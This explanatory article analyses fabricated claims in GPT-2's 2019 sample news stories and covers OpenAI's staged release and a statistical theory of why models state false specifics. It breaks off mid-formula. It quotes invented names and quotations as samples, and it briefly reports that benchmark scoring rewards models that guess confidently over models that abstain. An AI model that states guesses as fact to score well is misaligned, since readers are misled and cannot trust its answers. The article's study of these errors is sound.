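# GPT-2's fabricated news samples, and why language models invent specific claims about real people and events

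## How a language model writes text, and what counts as a fabrication

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of a text and writes by repeatedly choosing one. Such programs produce fluent sentences about real people, places and institutions, but some of the details are invented. In February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit research group in San Francisco, announced a language model called GPT-2 and published samples of its output. For one sample, a person wrote two opening sentences reporting the theft of nuclear material from a train in Cincinnati. GPT-2 wrote the rest of the news story, including a statement from "Tom Hicks, the U.S. Energy Secretary". The Energy Secretary at the time was Rick Perry, and nobody called Tom Hicks has ever held the office.

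### Predicting the next token

GPT-2 reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, according to *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the 2019 paper by Radford, Wu and colleagues that describes the model. They built the vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which starts from the 256 possible values of a byte and merges sequences that often occur together. A common word is usually one token, while a rare surname may take several.

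For any stretch of text up to 1,024 tokens long, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary: how likely that token is to come next. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text x, made up of the tokens s₁ to sₙ:

p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". Training makes the probabilities fit real text. The training program runs the model on a passage, takes the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and computes a loss of −log p. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 for the actual token gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.61. The program then adjusts GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters to reduce the average loss.

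The passages came from WebText, OpenAI's collection of about 8 million web pages. According to *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the OpenAI post that introduced GPT-2, the company took pages linked from the forum site Reddit if the link had earned at least three "karma" points from other users. That filter picks out pages that people found interesting or funny, but it does not test whether they are accurate. The loss does not test accuracy either, because it falls when the model gives a higher probability to a sentence on the page, even if the sentence is false.

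### One step of the loop, with numbers

The program computes a probability for each possible next token, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. Suppose the Cincinnati story so far ends with "said Tom". The probabilities below are made up for illustration, and the example treats each surname as a single token.

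| Next token | Made-up probability | After top-k sampling with k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Smith | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Wilson | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Miller | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Hicks | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| The other 50,253 tokens together | 0.50 | 0 |

The right-hand column shows top-k sampling, the method OpenAI used for its published samples. The program keeps the k most likely tokens, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1 (here by dividing by 0.50). It discards the other tokens because, although each is very unlikely, together they can have a lot of the probability, and drawing one can make a sentence incoherent. Radford and colleagues set k to 40 for the samples in their paper.

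With these numbers, the program draws "Hicks" about one time in six. If it does, it adds the name, and the next computation starts from text ending in "said Tom Hicks". A comma is now likely, followed by a job title. A title from the U.S. Department of Energy fits because the story has just mentioned that department. Further down, "Hicks said" is a likely continuation because the name is already in the text. The story is therefore consistent about who Hicks is, which a reader may take for a sign of reporting.

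Each pass through this loop takes the text so far and the parameters and outputs one more token, and no step looks anything up. If the program had drawn "Smith", the story would have had a Secretary Smith. Removing the randomness would not prevent fabrication. With k set to 1, the program always takes the most likely token, which is "Smith" under the made-up numbers, and there has been no Energy Secretary Tom Smith.

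The same loop also produces true statements. When many web pages repeat a fact, training adjusts the parameters so that the model gives the right words a high probability. Radford and colleagues estimate that the Gettysburg Address appears about 40 times in WebText. When they gave GPT-2 the first sentence and a half and always took the most likely token, the model reproduced the speech. When they sampled at random instead, the output followed the speech at first, then drifted into new text in a similar style, typically within 100 to 200 tokens.

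The same paper reports that GPT-2 correctly answered 4.1% of the questions in Natural Questions, a collection of factual questions. On the 1% of questions where it gave its answer the highest probability, it got 63.1% right, so the probabilities carry some information about truth but are an unreliable guide. GPT-2 gave a probability of 83.4% to its correct answer that Charles Darwin wrote *On the Origin of Species*, and 59.2% to its wrong answer that California is the largest US state by land area. Asked who appoints the chair of the Federal Reserve, it answered Janet Yellen, who had been the chair. OpenAI wrote in a model card, a short public description of the model and its limits, that models like GPT-2 "do not distinguish fact from fiction" and that it does not support uses that need the text to be true. Hugging Face's *gpt2 medium* page quotes the card.

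### Base models, post-training and retrieval

GPT-2 is a base model, which means it was trained only to predict text. Given a question, it writes text that could plausibly come next, which may or may not be an answer. The assistants most people know have also gone through post-training. In one common form, people compare several answers to the same prompt, and the model is then trained to give the kind of answer they preferred more often. A model can learn this way to follow instructions, to hedge, and to say that it does not know (called abstention by researchers).

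The assistant still writes by the same loop, and it still invents details. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama in May 2025 for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. The three chat systems, none of which searched the web, gave three different titles and years, all wrong.

Searching the web would have been a case of retrieval, in which a separate program fetches documents and adds them to the model's prompt. The loop then runs as before, but the text now contains the right title, so the model is far more likely to produce it. Retrieval already made a large difference in 2019. Radford and colleagues reported that GPT-2 scored 4.1% on a set of questions, while systems that searched for documents and extracted answers from them scored 30 to 50% on the same kind of question. Retrieval makes a correct answer more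 likely but doesn't guarantee one, since the model can still misread a document or add to it.

### The definition and its boundaries

A fabrication is a specific claim (a name, figure, date, quotation or event) that a model states as fact and that is false or has no source. A guess that the model marks as a guess does not count. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, argue for the same restriction because a confident error gives the reader no warning, unlike an open "I am not sure". Of the 24 researchers they surveyed who had published on the subject, 23 agreed that confident errors and open uncertainty need separating, and 4 had separated them in their own work.

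The definition includes "or has no source" because many invented details are impossible to disprove. In another of OpenAI's samples, the singer Miley Cyrus shoplifts while wearing a black hoodie. The shoplifting never happened, so no record can confirm or disprove the hoodie's colour.

Some researchers measure claims against the training data instead of the world. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) defines a hallucination, the research literature's wider word for fluent output that is false or unsupported, as any claim that the training data do not support. Under this definition, a correct claim is a hallucination if it is missing from the data, but a falsehood that the data support is not. This suits an experimenter who controls the data and wants to know what a model learned from them, but a newspaper reader has no access to the data and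 cares whether the Energy Secretary exists. Text from the web contains errors, but Kalai and colleagues observe that the difference would matter less with error-free training data, because every false claim would then also be unsupported.

A model can be wrong because it copies an error that a person made on a web page. Such a claim is a repeated error rather than a fabrication, provided someone can find the page. For GPT-2 that is often impossible, since OpenAI released only a subset of WebText. The workable rule is to treat a false specific claim as a fabrication until someone finds an earlier source, although this will misclassify some repeated errors.

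Disinformation is falsehood that people spread with the intention to deceive, whoever or whatever wrote it. Kahn (2019), in *This Article Is Fake News. But It’s Also The Work of AI*, reprinted the Cincinnati story for readers of *Fortune* and labelled it as machine-written. The story contained fabrications but deceived nobody. The same text would have been disinformation if someone had posted it without the label to frighten people in Cincinnati. OpenAI cited this kind of misuse as its reason for withholding the full model.

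Fiction needs a different test because the user wants the model to invent things. One of OpenAI's prompts has Legolas and Gimli, characters from *The Lord of the Rings*, advancing on a band of orcs, and GPT-2 continued it with a battle. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) handles such cases by identifying which world a claim is supposed to describe. In its example, a passage states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, a user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. That reply is wrong if the user was asking about the stories, but correct if the user was asking about the real London. GPT-2's battle scene makes no claim about the actual world, so nothing in it can be a fabrication.

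A model can also contradict the text in front of it. Radford and colleagues found that GPT-2's summaries of news articles sometimes confused how many cars were in a crash, or whether a logo was on a hat or a shirt. A reader can catch those mistakes by checking the article, but catching the error about Tom Hicks's office takes knowledge from outside the text. Kalai and colleagues follow earlier surveys in calling errors against the prompt intrinsic, and errors against the training data or external reality extrinsic. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) instead uses three categories, separating claims that conflict with a supplied document, claims that contradict known facts, and claims that nothing establishes. The claim about Hicks's office belongs to the second category and the colour of the hoodie to the third. Both count as fabrications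 under the definition used here.

### A false premise and a misplaced quotation

The person who wrote the prompt invented the theft in the Cincinnati story. It makes sense to attribute the premise to the user and each specific added after it to the model, so Hicks, his title and his statement count as fabrications by GPT-2, and the theft does not. They count even though GPT-2 was continuing a made-up story, because the prompt gives no sign of being fiction. It names a real city and reads like a wire report. Hicks also differs from Gimli because the story gives him a real public office that he never held. Even if the theft had happened, the Energy Secretary would have been Rick Perry.

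An assistant that accepts a false premise without adding to it has failed to correct an error, but it has not fabricated anything. Kim and colleagues cite a classic question from psychology: how many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark? People readily answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. A model that gives the same answer has also failed to correct the question.

The misplaced quotation comes from an essay on the causes of the US Civil War, another of the samples that OpenAI published. In it, GPT-2 wrote that Thomas Jefferson said in 1791, "Our Constitution was made only for a moral and religious people." John Adams wrote that sentence and the one that follows it in the essay, word for word, in a letter to officers of the Massachusetts militia on 11 October 1798 (*From John Adams to Massachusetts Militia*).

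The sentence contains several atomic claims, the smallest statements that someone can check separately, and the definition of fabrication applies to each one. The wording is in the historical record, but Jefferson didn't say it and the date is wrong, so only the speaker and the year are fabrications. GPT-2 had probably memorised the wording, as Radford and colleagues found it had with other famous quotations and speeches, and Jefferson's name and a date from the right period were probably plausible text to put before it. A page in WebText may have already credited Jefferson, in which case GPT-2 repeated an existing error.

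### Why some researchers say "confabulation"

To hallucinate is to perceive something that is not there, but a language model that writes a false date has not perceived anything. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, argue that a better metaphor would help both researchers and the public understand these systems. Confabulation is a term from neurology and psychiatry. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, a 2026 article that compares human and machine errors, describes confabulations as false memories that fill gaps in a person's recollection. They are often coherent and detailed, and the person does not intend to deceive. The term fits Tom Hicks rather well, because the model supplied an official where the story needed one.

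Researchers have since given the word "confabulation" incompatible technical meanings. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a 2024 paper, defines it as a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes when the program draws different random numbers. The paper's example is a question about a cancer drug that a model sometimes answers correctly and sometimes not. Kim and colleagues reserve the word for errors that persist however one rephrases the question or changes the sampling settings. They would call the wrong cancer-drug answer a "semantic illusion", because the model can get it right. They also cite a survey in which 40.46% of researchers preferred "fabrication". In everyday English, a person who fabricates evidence means to deceive, but when applied to a language model, the word describes the claim and implies no motive.

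## The samples OpenAI published with GPT-2 in February 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in a post with eight samples, each made up of a human-written prompt and GPT-2's continuation. The model had more than ten times as many parameters as its predecessor, GPT, and OpenAI had trained it on more than ten times as much text, 40 gigabytes. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) lists news sites among the largest sources of that text, including the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post*, the BBC, the *Guardian*, CNN and Reuters.

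GPT-2's design was close to GPT's, but its output surprised people. The model could keep the same topic, characters and genre for a page. Branwen (2019), in *GPT-2 Neural Network Poetry*, judged that the best samples could "almost fool a sloppy reader", which he had not seen from earlier generators that wrote one letter or symbol at a time.

Radford and colleagues gave the same passages to GPT-2 and to a version with 117 million parameters, the size of the original GPT. One passage came from a history of a US Army company in the Civil War. The small model wrote two paragraphs about a soldier, ended the document and began a news report from Moscow about Syria. GPT-2 wrote about the army for all 256 tokens, introducing a new officer, Captain James J. Dall, and describing his career posting by posting.

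OpenAI listed three failures its staff had observed: repetitive text, unnatural changes of topic, and failures of "world modeling", such as fires that burn under water. The published samples have some of these faults too. In a rant against recycling, GPT-2 came back to packaging five times in one sentence. In the *Lord of the Rings* battle, Gimli, himself a dwarf, tells somebody "You are in good hands, dwarf".

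The list leaves out false statements that could easily have been true, such as the claim that the Energy Secretary was called Tom Hicks. Readers can't reject that claim by common sense, as they can a fire under water.

### The Cincinnati story, claim by claim

The prompt for the nuclear-theft story is 16 words long. GPT-2 wrote the remaining 170 or so words on its first try, including the names of every person, agency and station.

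Government pages are enough to check the officials and offices in the story. The Department of Energy's *Secretaries of Energy* lists the 15 people who led the department between 1977 and January 2021. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a separate agency that licenses nuclear materials, describes one of its offices in *Office of Nuclear Material Safety and Safeguards*. The table below lists the claims in the order they appear in the story.

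| Claim | Written by | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody stole a carriage of nuclear materials in Cincinnati | The person | The theft never happened | Invented premise |
| It happened on "the downtown train line" between Covington and Ashland stations | GPT-2 | Covington, Kentucky, is across the river from Cincinnati; Ashland, Kentucky, is more than 100 miles away | Real place names, implausible as a downtown line |
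| The Department of Energy emailed Ohio news outlets and is working with the Federal Railroad Administration to find the thief | GPT-2 | Both agencies exist, but there was no thief to find | False |
| Tom Hicks is the Energy Secretary | GPT-2 | The Department of Energy lists Rick Perry from 2 March 2017 to 1 December 2019, and no Hicks at any time | False |
| Hicks warned in a statement of harm to health, the workforce and the economy | GPT-2 | No such Secretary and no such event | Invented quotation |
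| The material came from the University of Cincinnati's Research Triangle Park nuclear research site | GPT-2 | Research Triangle Park is in North Carolina, and a private foundation there owns it | False |
| The NRC did not immediately release any information | GPT-2 | It had no theft to report | True, but only because nothing happened |
| The Department of Energy's Office of Nuclear Material Safety and Security is leading the investigation | GPT-2 | The closest match is the NRC's Office of Nuclear Material Safety and Safeguards | False |
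| Hicks called the safety of people, the environment and the nuclear stockpile the highest priority | GPT-2 | No such Secretary and no such event | Invented quotation |

Old training data doesn't easily explain the error about Hicks, because WebText contains links up to December 2017 and so covers Perry's first nine months in office. When Radford and colleagues asked GPT-2 who headed the Department of Homeland Security in 2017, it correctly answered John Kelly, a member of the same cabinet, with a probability of 47.0%. That doesn't prove that GPT-2 would have named Perry if asked, and the prompt for the Cincinnati story didn't ask who held his post.

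GPT-2 got one word of the investigating office's name wrong and put the office in the wrong agency. The real one is the Office of Nuclear Material Safety and Safeguards. In nuclear regulation, "safeguards" are controls that keep material from going missing, so the real office fits a story about a theft well. Its name was in public use long before OpenAI collected WebText, since it appears in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013). The real name, or something like it, was probably in GPT-2's training data.

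The story reads like reporting largely because of its attributions. GPT-2 credited its information to an email, a statement and a news release, none of which exists. It also included the line reporters use when an agency has not replied. The quotations are worded less carefully. Hicks promises to "secure the theft", an odd goal for the government, and the office leads "that team's investigation" although the story has not mentioned a team. The text ends without closing the last quotation.

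### A tabloid story and a homework essay

The prompt for the Miley Cyrus sample says she was caught shoplifting from Abercrombie and Fitch on Hollywood Boulevard. GPT-2 added that she was 19. She was 26 in February 2019, and had last been 19 in November 2012. Web pages from that period would have given her age as 19, and training on undated pages does not teach a model to favor a newer age over an older one. The age also conflicts with the sample's description of her hoodie, which has "Blurred Lines" on the front. That is the title of a Robin Thicke song from 2013, when Cyrus was already 20.

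GPT-2 then wrote "Scroll down for video", a stock phrase on the website of the British tabloid the *Daily Mail*, and a photo caption that repeats the prompt's sentence and ends in "(pictured)", though there was no video or photo. The caption follows a real format. Among the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles that Radford and colleagues used to test summarisation, one has a caption ending in "(pictured)", and another has a caption that opens with a short tag and a colon, as GPT-2's does. On a real page these words accompany a video or photo, but GPT-2 reproduced them as part of the genre. It did the same when it continued OpenAI's description of GPT-2, writing "Figure 1" and a caption with no figure.

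The prompt for the Civil War essay was only a homework question, so it contained no false premise. GPT-2 began with a byline, "By Donny Ferguson", although no person wrote the essay. The second paragraph contains the John Adams sentence that GPT-2 attributed to Thomas Jefferson, followed later by a quotation about governments "contrived for the benefit of the rich" with no speaker named. GPT-2 also contradicted itself, writing that the founders cared little about states' rights and, in the next sentence, explaining the war as a reaction to the federal government taking power from the states.

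### What a reader would have to check

Some of the errors are invented entities: a Secretary Hicks, an office in the Department of Energy, an email, a video. A search for one of these finds nothing, or finds someone else with the same name. That result proves the entity was invented only if there is a complete list to check, as there is for Energy Secretaries. The public has no complete list of the department's emails to Ohio newsrooms, so the reason to reject the claim about the email is that the theft never happened.

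Other errors join real entities in a false relation. The University of Cincinnati and Research Triangle Park both exist, but the possessive between them wrongly makes the park part of the university. Cyrus's age is the same kind of error, because she was once 19. These errors are harder to notice than an invented official, because a quick search will confirm that every name in the sentence is real.

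The Adams sentence is a real quotation attributed to the wrong speaker. A reader who searched only for the wording would find it and might assume the quotation was accurate. They would also need to check the speaker and date against the original letter.

The sorting isn't perfect, since Hicks's statements have both an invented speaker and invented wording, and the office could count as a real one that GPT-2 misnamed and moved. But the groups are useful for judging how much a sample's realism should worry anyone. Without research, a reader can easily catch GPT-2's most obvious mistakes, such as the four-horned unicorns in another sample, but not the false possessive.

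### How much choosing went into the samples

OpenAI recorded how many tries each sample took. The Cincinnati story, the *Lord of the Rings* battle and the continuation of OpenAI's own text each took one. The Cyrus story took two, the essay took five, and a news report about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes took ten. An acceptance speech by a resurrected John F. Kennedy and the recycling rant took 25 each. In total, OpenAI generated 70 outputs and published eight. The other 62 were not necessarily bad, because for the unicorn report, at least, OpenAI picked a favourite from a batch of ten.

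With enough tries, even a poor generator will produce something good. If a share q of outputs is good and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one good output in n tries is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With one good output in ten, 25 tries give 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%.

| Share of outputs that are good | 1 try | 2 tries | 5 tries | 10 tries | 25 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 97% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |
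| 10% | 10% | 19% | 41% | 65% | 93% |
| 2% | 2% | 4% | 10% | 18% | 40% |

The Kennedy speech is therefore weak evidence about GPT-2's typical output. A model that failed nine times out of ten could easily have produced it, and one that failed 49 times out of 50 might have. The Cincinnati story is better evidence because it wasn't chosen from several outputs.

OpenAI still chose which prompts to publish, which it acknowledged in a footnote as "meta-cherry-picking", while maintaining that the samples were not too unrepresentative. It reported that about half of the outputs were reasonable on topics common in the training data, such as Brexit, Miley Cyrus and *The Lord of the Rings*, and that GPT-2 could do poorly on technical or obscure ones. At that rate, a person who tried six familiar prompts once each would expect three good first tries, the number OpenAI published. The company didn't report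 how many prompts it tried and dropped.

Hugh Zhang, an editor at the online AI magazine The Gradient, objected to OpenAI's choice of prompts in the magazine's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), because sentences that would normally be nonsense can seem to fit when the prompt is about talking unicorns. He pointed out that GPT-2 first gave the animals one horn and then four, and that it described a new discovery as a two-century-old mystery. The objection is weaker for the Cincinnati story, whose prompt describes a crime that could happen.

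OpenAI's figure of 50% also measures how often samples read well, which is what "reasonable" means there, rather than how often they were accurate. The Cincinnati story evidently counted as reasonable despite its false Secretary and misplaced research park. Picking the most readable of 25 outputs would remove repetition and sudden changes of topic, but not invented officials who sounded plausible. The number of tries is therefore some evidence of how often GPT-2 was fluent, but almost none of how often it was correct.

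### Unselected output

OpenAI also published unselected samples. Its instructions for the code, copied in OpenAI's *gpt 2*, describe a folder of samples from the full model, some generated without a prompt and some continuing web pages that the model had not seen in training. When Zhang criticised GPT-2's raw output, he first linked to the wrong samples. After Alec Radford pointed out the mistake, Zhang looked at the right ones and added a correction saying they were much closer to the chosen stories than he had thought. Because Zhang was a critic, his correction is fairly good evidence that OpenAI's eight chosen samples were not just lucky outputs from a much worse model.

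The unselected completions in the paper by Radford and colleagues contain many false details. Given part of an encyclopedia-style article on Muslim Spain, GPT-2 described a victory by "Ferdinand IX" at the Battle of Poitiers in March 1189. Spain has never had a Ferdinand IX, and the well-known battles of Poitiers, which is in France, took place in 732 and 1356. The same sentence correctly dates Saladin's conquest of Jerusalem to 1187, and the next paragraph correctly dates the end of the Reconquista to 1492.

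GPT-2's account of Captain Dall has similar problems. It says he was born in 1829 "during the Revolution", which had ended in 1783, and joined his father in the army in 1836, when he would have been about seven. After the Civil War, he is promoted to second lieutenant, two ranks below captain.

GPT-2 invented people and dates when given the passages about Spain and the army company, which were ordinary web text on historical subjects. These two examples show that it can invent details even without a made-up prompt like the crime a person wrote for the Cincinnati story.

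Another test shows how much the details depend on random sampling. Radford and colleagues had GPT-2 continue the same cake recipe six times. One continuation describes a different cake, credited to an author called "Momma Made". In another, the cake bakes for 30 to 40 minutes at 350 degrees. A third abandons the recipe and describes the writer's failures on Christmas morning.

To test whether GPT-2 had copied such passages, Radford and colleagues measured what share of the eight-word sequences in its output also occur in its training data. The share was below 1% in most samples, and more than 30% of samples had no overlap. The median for human-written web pages held back from training was 2.6%. GPT-2 therefore repeated its training text less than those pages did, so its samples are unlikely to be patchworks of existing articles. But a name and a job title are shorter than eight words, so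 the test cannot rule out that GPT-2 took a pairing like "Jefferson said" from a page.

In May 2019 OpenAI released a much larger collection, the output dataset, for research on bias, detection and misuse. For each of four model sizes, it has 250,000 texts sampled from all tokens and 250,000 sampled from only the 40 most likely tokens at each step (k = 40). In total it contains two million machine-written texts, plus 250,000 WebText documents for comparison.

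The dataset can be used to calculate rates because it has a known total, which the eight samples lack. Someone who checked 400 of the texts, drawn at random, could estimate the share with a false name or date to within about five percentage points. Checking would be slow because the texts have no labels showing which claims are true. The estimate would apply to GPT-2's output in general, which includes recipes, forum posts and fiction, rather than to news stories written to a prompt.

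### The decision to withhold the full model

In February 2019 OpenAI released only the smallest of its four GPT-2 models, with a technical paper and code for sampling. It withheld the larger models, the training code and the dataset, citing the risk that people would use large models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. Its examples were misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam and phishing. These are all deliberate misuses, and OpenAI did not list the risk that someone using the model honestly would spread a false claim.

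OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It accepted that other researchers could build the same thing, but said it wanted to limit who could do so at first and give people time to discuss the consequences. It promised to return to the subject in six months.

In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) described the academic reaction to the decision as largely negative. Critics said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to get publicity. Howard, who had helped develop some of the methods behind such models, agreed that there was no real leap in the algorithm, but argued that showing people something can be done often matters more than a technical advance. He said every layperson he had talked to was amazed.

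The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, complained that OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of risks instead of a rigorous assessment, and had let a few journalists use the full model while academics could not. Headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse" followed, and outside experts could not test the claims in them.

The EFF also rejected OpenAI's description of its policy as "responsible disclosure". In computer security, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker, waits for a repair and then publishes. Fake news has no manufacturer who can repair it, and OpenAI had set no date for publication. I think setting a date could have fixed the second problem, but the analogy would still fail because of the first.

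Zhang argued for release by distinguishing destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. Knowing about a bomb does not protect anyone from it, but a deception loses much of its power once people know it is possible. High-school students can use Photoshop, he wrote, and society has survived it because everyone knows photos can be faked. He also thought none of the published samples was good enough for direct misuse, and said OpenAI should commit to a release date if it disagreed.

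The Photoshop argument fits some of GPT-2's errors better than others. General suspicion might lead a reader to look up the Energy Secretary, but it wouldn't show them which of a story's dozen details is wrong. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply also published in The Gradient, defended OpenAI and disputed the near-universal assumption that access to AI is good in itself.

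Howard estimated the cost of getting around the decision. OpenAI's previous model had taken eight graphics processors a month to train, and GPT-2 was about ten times larger, so he assumed 80 processors for a month. Ten rented servers at about $5,300 each come to roughly $50,000, which he doubled to $100,000 to allow for trial and error. A government planning to interfere in an election could easily pay that, but small organisations that wanted to study the model or defend against it often could not. A sudden release, however, would have given nobody time to prepare. Howard reached no verdict because both choices looked bad to him.

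### The staged release

In May 2019 OpenAI adopted a plan it called staged release, in which it would publish increasingly large models and study the effects of each before releasing the next. Solaiman and colleagues give the timeline, though their parameter counts are slightly higher than those in OpenAI's first publications.

| Month in 2019 | Model released | Released with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper and sampling code |
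| May | 355 million | Output dataset and part of WebText |
| August | 774 million | First version of the report by Solaiman and colleagues |
| November | 1.5 billion | Updated report and a program for detecting GPT-2's text |

OpenAI also gave outside researchers access to the larger models, which partly addressed the EFF's complaint. By August it had four partners: Cornell University, the University of Oregon, the University of Texas at Austin and a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute. Under the standard agreement that Solaiman and colleagues summarise, partners had to show OpenAI their manuscripts 30 days before sending them to a publisher, and OpenAI could block publication on safety grounds.

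By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Although the model had as many parameters as GPT-2, it performed significantly worse, according to Leahy's *Addendum*. Students at Brown University did publish a similar model, partly to show that it was feasible.

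Howard had expected a replication to take at least a couple of months, and it did. The delay limited access for part of a year, which is about as much as OpenAI had claimed it would do. It is harder to establish whether the delay did any good, because nobody can observe what would have happened after a full release in February.

OpenAI released the full model in November 2019. Larger language models were already public by then, but OpenAI wanted to complete the plan as a test case for other developers. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Solaiman and colleagues based that finding on monitoring public forums, where they found some talk of misuse but no sign of working tools, and they cautioned that states and sophisticated criminals would be harder to observe. They also conceded that secrecy was no longer workable, since a determined group could rebuild the model from what OpenAI had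 already described.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, a 2023 review of release methods, notes that some researchers still recommend staged release, which OpenAI used for GPT-2, and describes how it can fail. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the model itself, but the model leaked after 12 days.

After the November release, anyone with a suitable computer could study fabrication by giving GPT-2 the Cincinnati prompt a thousand times and counting how many different Energy Secretaries it named.

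## The statistical theory of why models state false specifics

Random sampling explains how a false name gets into a particular story, but not why a trained model gives false names so much probability, or whether cleaner training text would stop it. Kalai and colleagues argued in September 2025 that cleaner text would not be enough. Some facts follow no pattern, so a model cannot work them out from other text, yet ordinary training pushes it to write such facts about as often as people do. Their second argument, about assistants, is that most of the tests developers use to compare models score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, so a model that guesses scores higher than one that abstains.

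### Using a language model as a classifier

The argument about training compares generating text with an easier task called Is-It-Valid, which is to decide whether a plausible piece of text is valid or an error. V is the set of valid texts, including "I don't know", and E is the set of errors. Half the test items are drawn from p, the distribution of real text, which the theory assumes contains no errors. The other half are drawn uniformly at random from E.

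Any language model can take this test because it assigns a probability p̂(x) to every text x. The rule is to label x valid if p̂(x) is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and to label it an error otherwise. Kalai and colleagues proved that for every model

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a text the model writes is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of Is-It-Valid items that the rule labels wrongly.
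- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is tiny when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- δ is |p̂(T) − p(T)|, where T is the set of texts above the threshold. It measures how far the share of the model's own output that falls in T differs from the share of real text that does.

The proof has two cases, one for each kind of text that gets the wrong label. The first is an error that the model writes with a probability above the threshold, 1/|E|. Each such error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. The second is a valid text below the threshold. Suppose such texts make up 30% of real text, and so 15% of the test. Then 30% of the model's output, give or take δ, must also fall below the threshold. Valid texts below the threshold can make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's total output, because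 each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, and the rest of the output below the threshold must be errors.

The table applies the bound to one person's birthday. The valid answers are the right date and "I don't know", and the other 364 dates are wrong. The real text always gives the right date.

| What the model answers | err_iiv | δ | Lower bound on err | Actual err |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every date equally often | 0.5 | 0 | 0.995 | 0.997 |
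| Always the right date | 0 | 0 | below 0 | 0 |
| Always "I don't know" | 0.5 | 1 | below 0 | 0 |
| Always 1 January, which is wrong | 0.501 | 1 | below 0 | 1 |

The bound is almost exact for the model that spreads its guesses evenly. The bottom two models both have a δ of 1, but one is never wrong and the other always is, so a large δ allows abstention but doesn't guarantee it.

### Why training makes δ small

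Training lowers the average of −log p̂(x) over real text. Suppose a model gives the texts in T a total probability of 0.7, but they make up only 0.6 of real text, so δ is 0.1. Now multiply the probability of every text in T by a factor s, and rescale so that all the probabilities again add up to 1. The average loss becomes

L(s) = L(1) − p(T)·ln s + ln(s·p̂(T) + 1 − p̂(T))

The slope of this curve at s = 1 is p̂(T) − p(T), or 0.1 in the example, so making s slightly smaller than 1 lowers the loss. Whenever δ is not zero, a simple adjustment like this would improve the model. Training a large network consists of finding such adjustments, so δ should be small by the end of training.

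A small δ is a weak form of calibration, which means that the probabilities a model assigns match how often the outcomes occur. If a weather forecaster is calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance. Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which show that its probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. This support is indirect because multiple-choice calibration and δ are different quantities.

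The reasoning concerns the loss on real text in general, which can be high even when the loss on the training pages is low. A model that only recited its training pages would never write a new falsehood, but its δ would be large because it would give no probability to any other real text. GPT-2 was not such a model, since Radford and colleagues found little of its output in WebText.

### Facts that appear once

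When δ is small, a base model makes many errors wherever Is-It-Valid is hard. It is easy for spelling, where a few regularities cover most words, but hard for birthdays, because knowing a thousand of them doesn't help predict the next one. Kalai and colleagues call facts like birthdays arbitrary. In their model, each question has a list of possible answers, and the correct one is chosen at random, independently of every other question.

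If the training text never answers a question, the trained model does not depend on the answer. The proof can therefore treat a person's birthday as if it were chosen at random after training ended. However the model labels the possible dates, it will be right on average half the time on Is-It-Valid items about that person. The bound doubles err_iiv, and twice one half is 1, so it covers the full share of questions that the training text leaves unanswered.

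In 1953, I. J. Good published Alan Turing's method for estimating the missing mass, which is the probability that the next observation will be something new. This probability is close to the share of observations so far that occurred exactly once. When one training example is removed at random, its fact is absent from the remaining examples only if it appeared once. The share of examples whose facts appear once is therefore the chance that a randomly chosen example would have been new to a model trained on all the others. On average, the estimate differs from the true probability by at most 1/N for a sample of N examples.

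The singleton rate, sr, applies this to training data. It is the number of questions that the data answer exactly once, divided by the number of examples. If eight of ten examples give Albert Einstein's birthday and the other two give the birthdays of two obscure people, sr is 0.2, although two of the three people appear only once. For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues proved that, with a probability of at least 99%,

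err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

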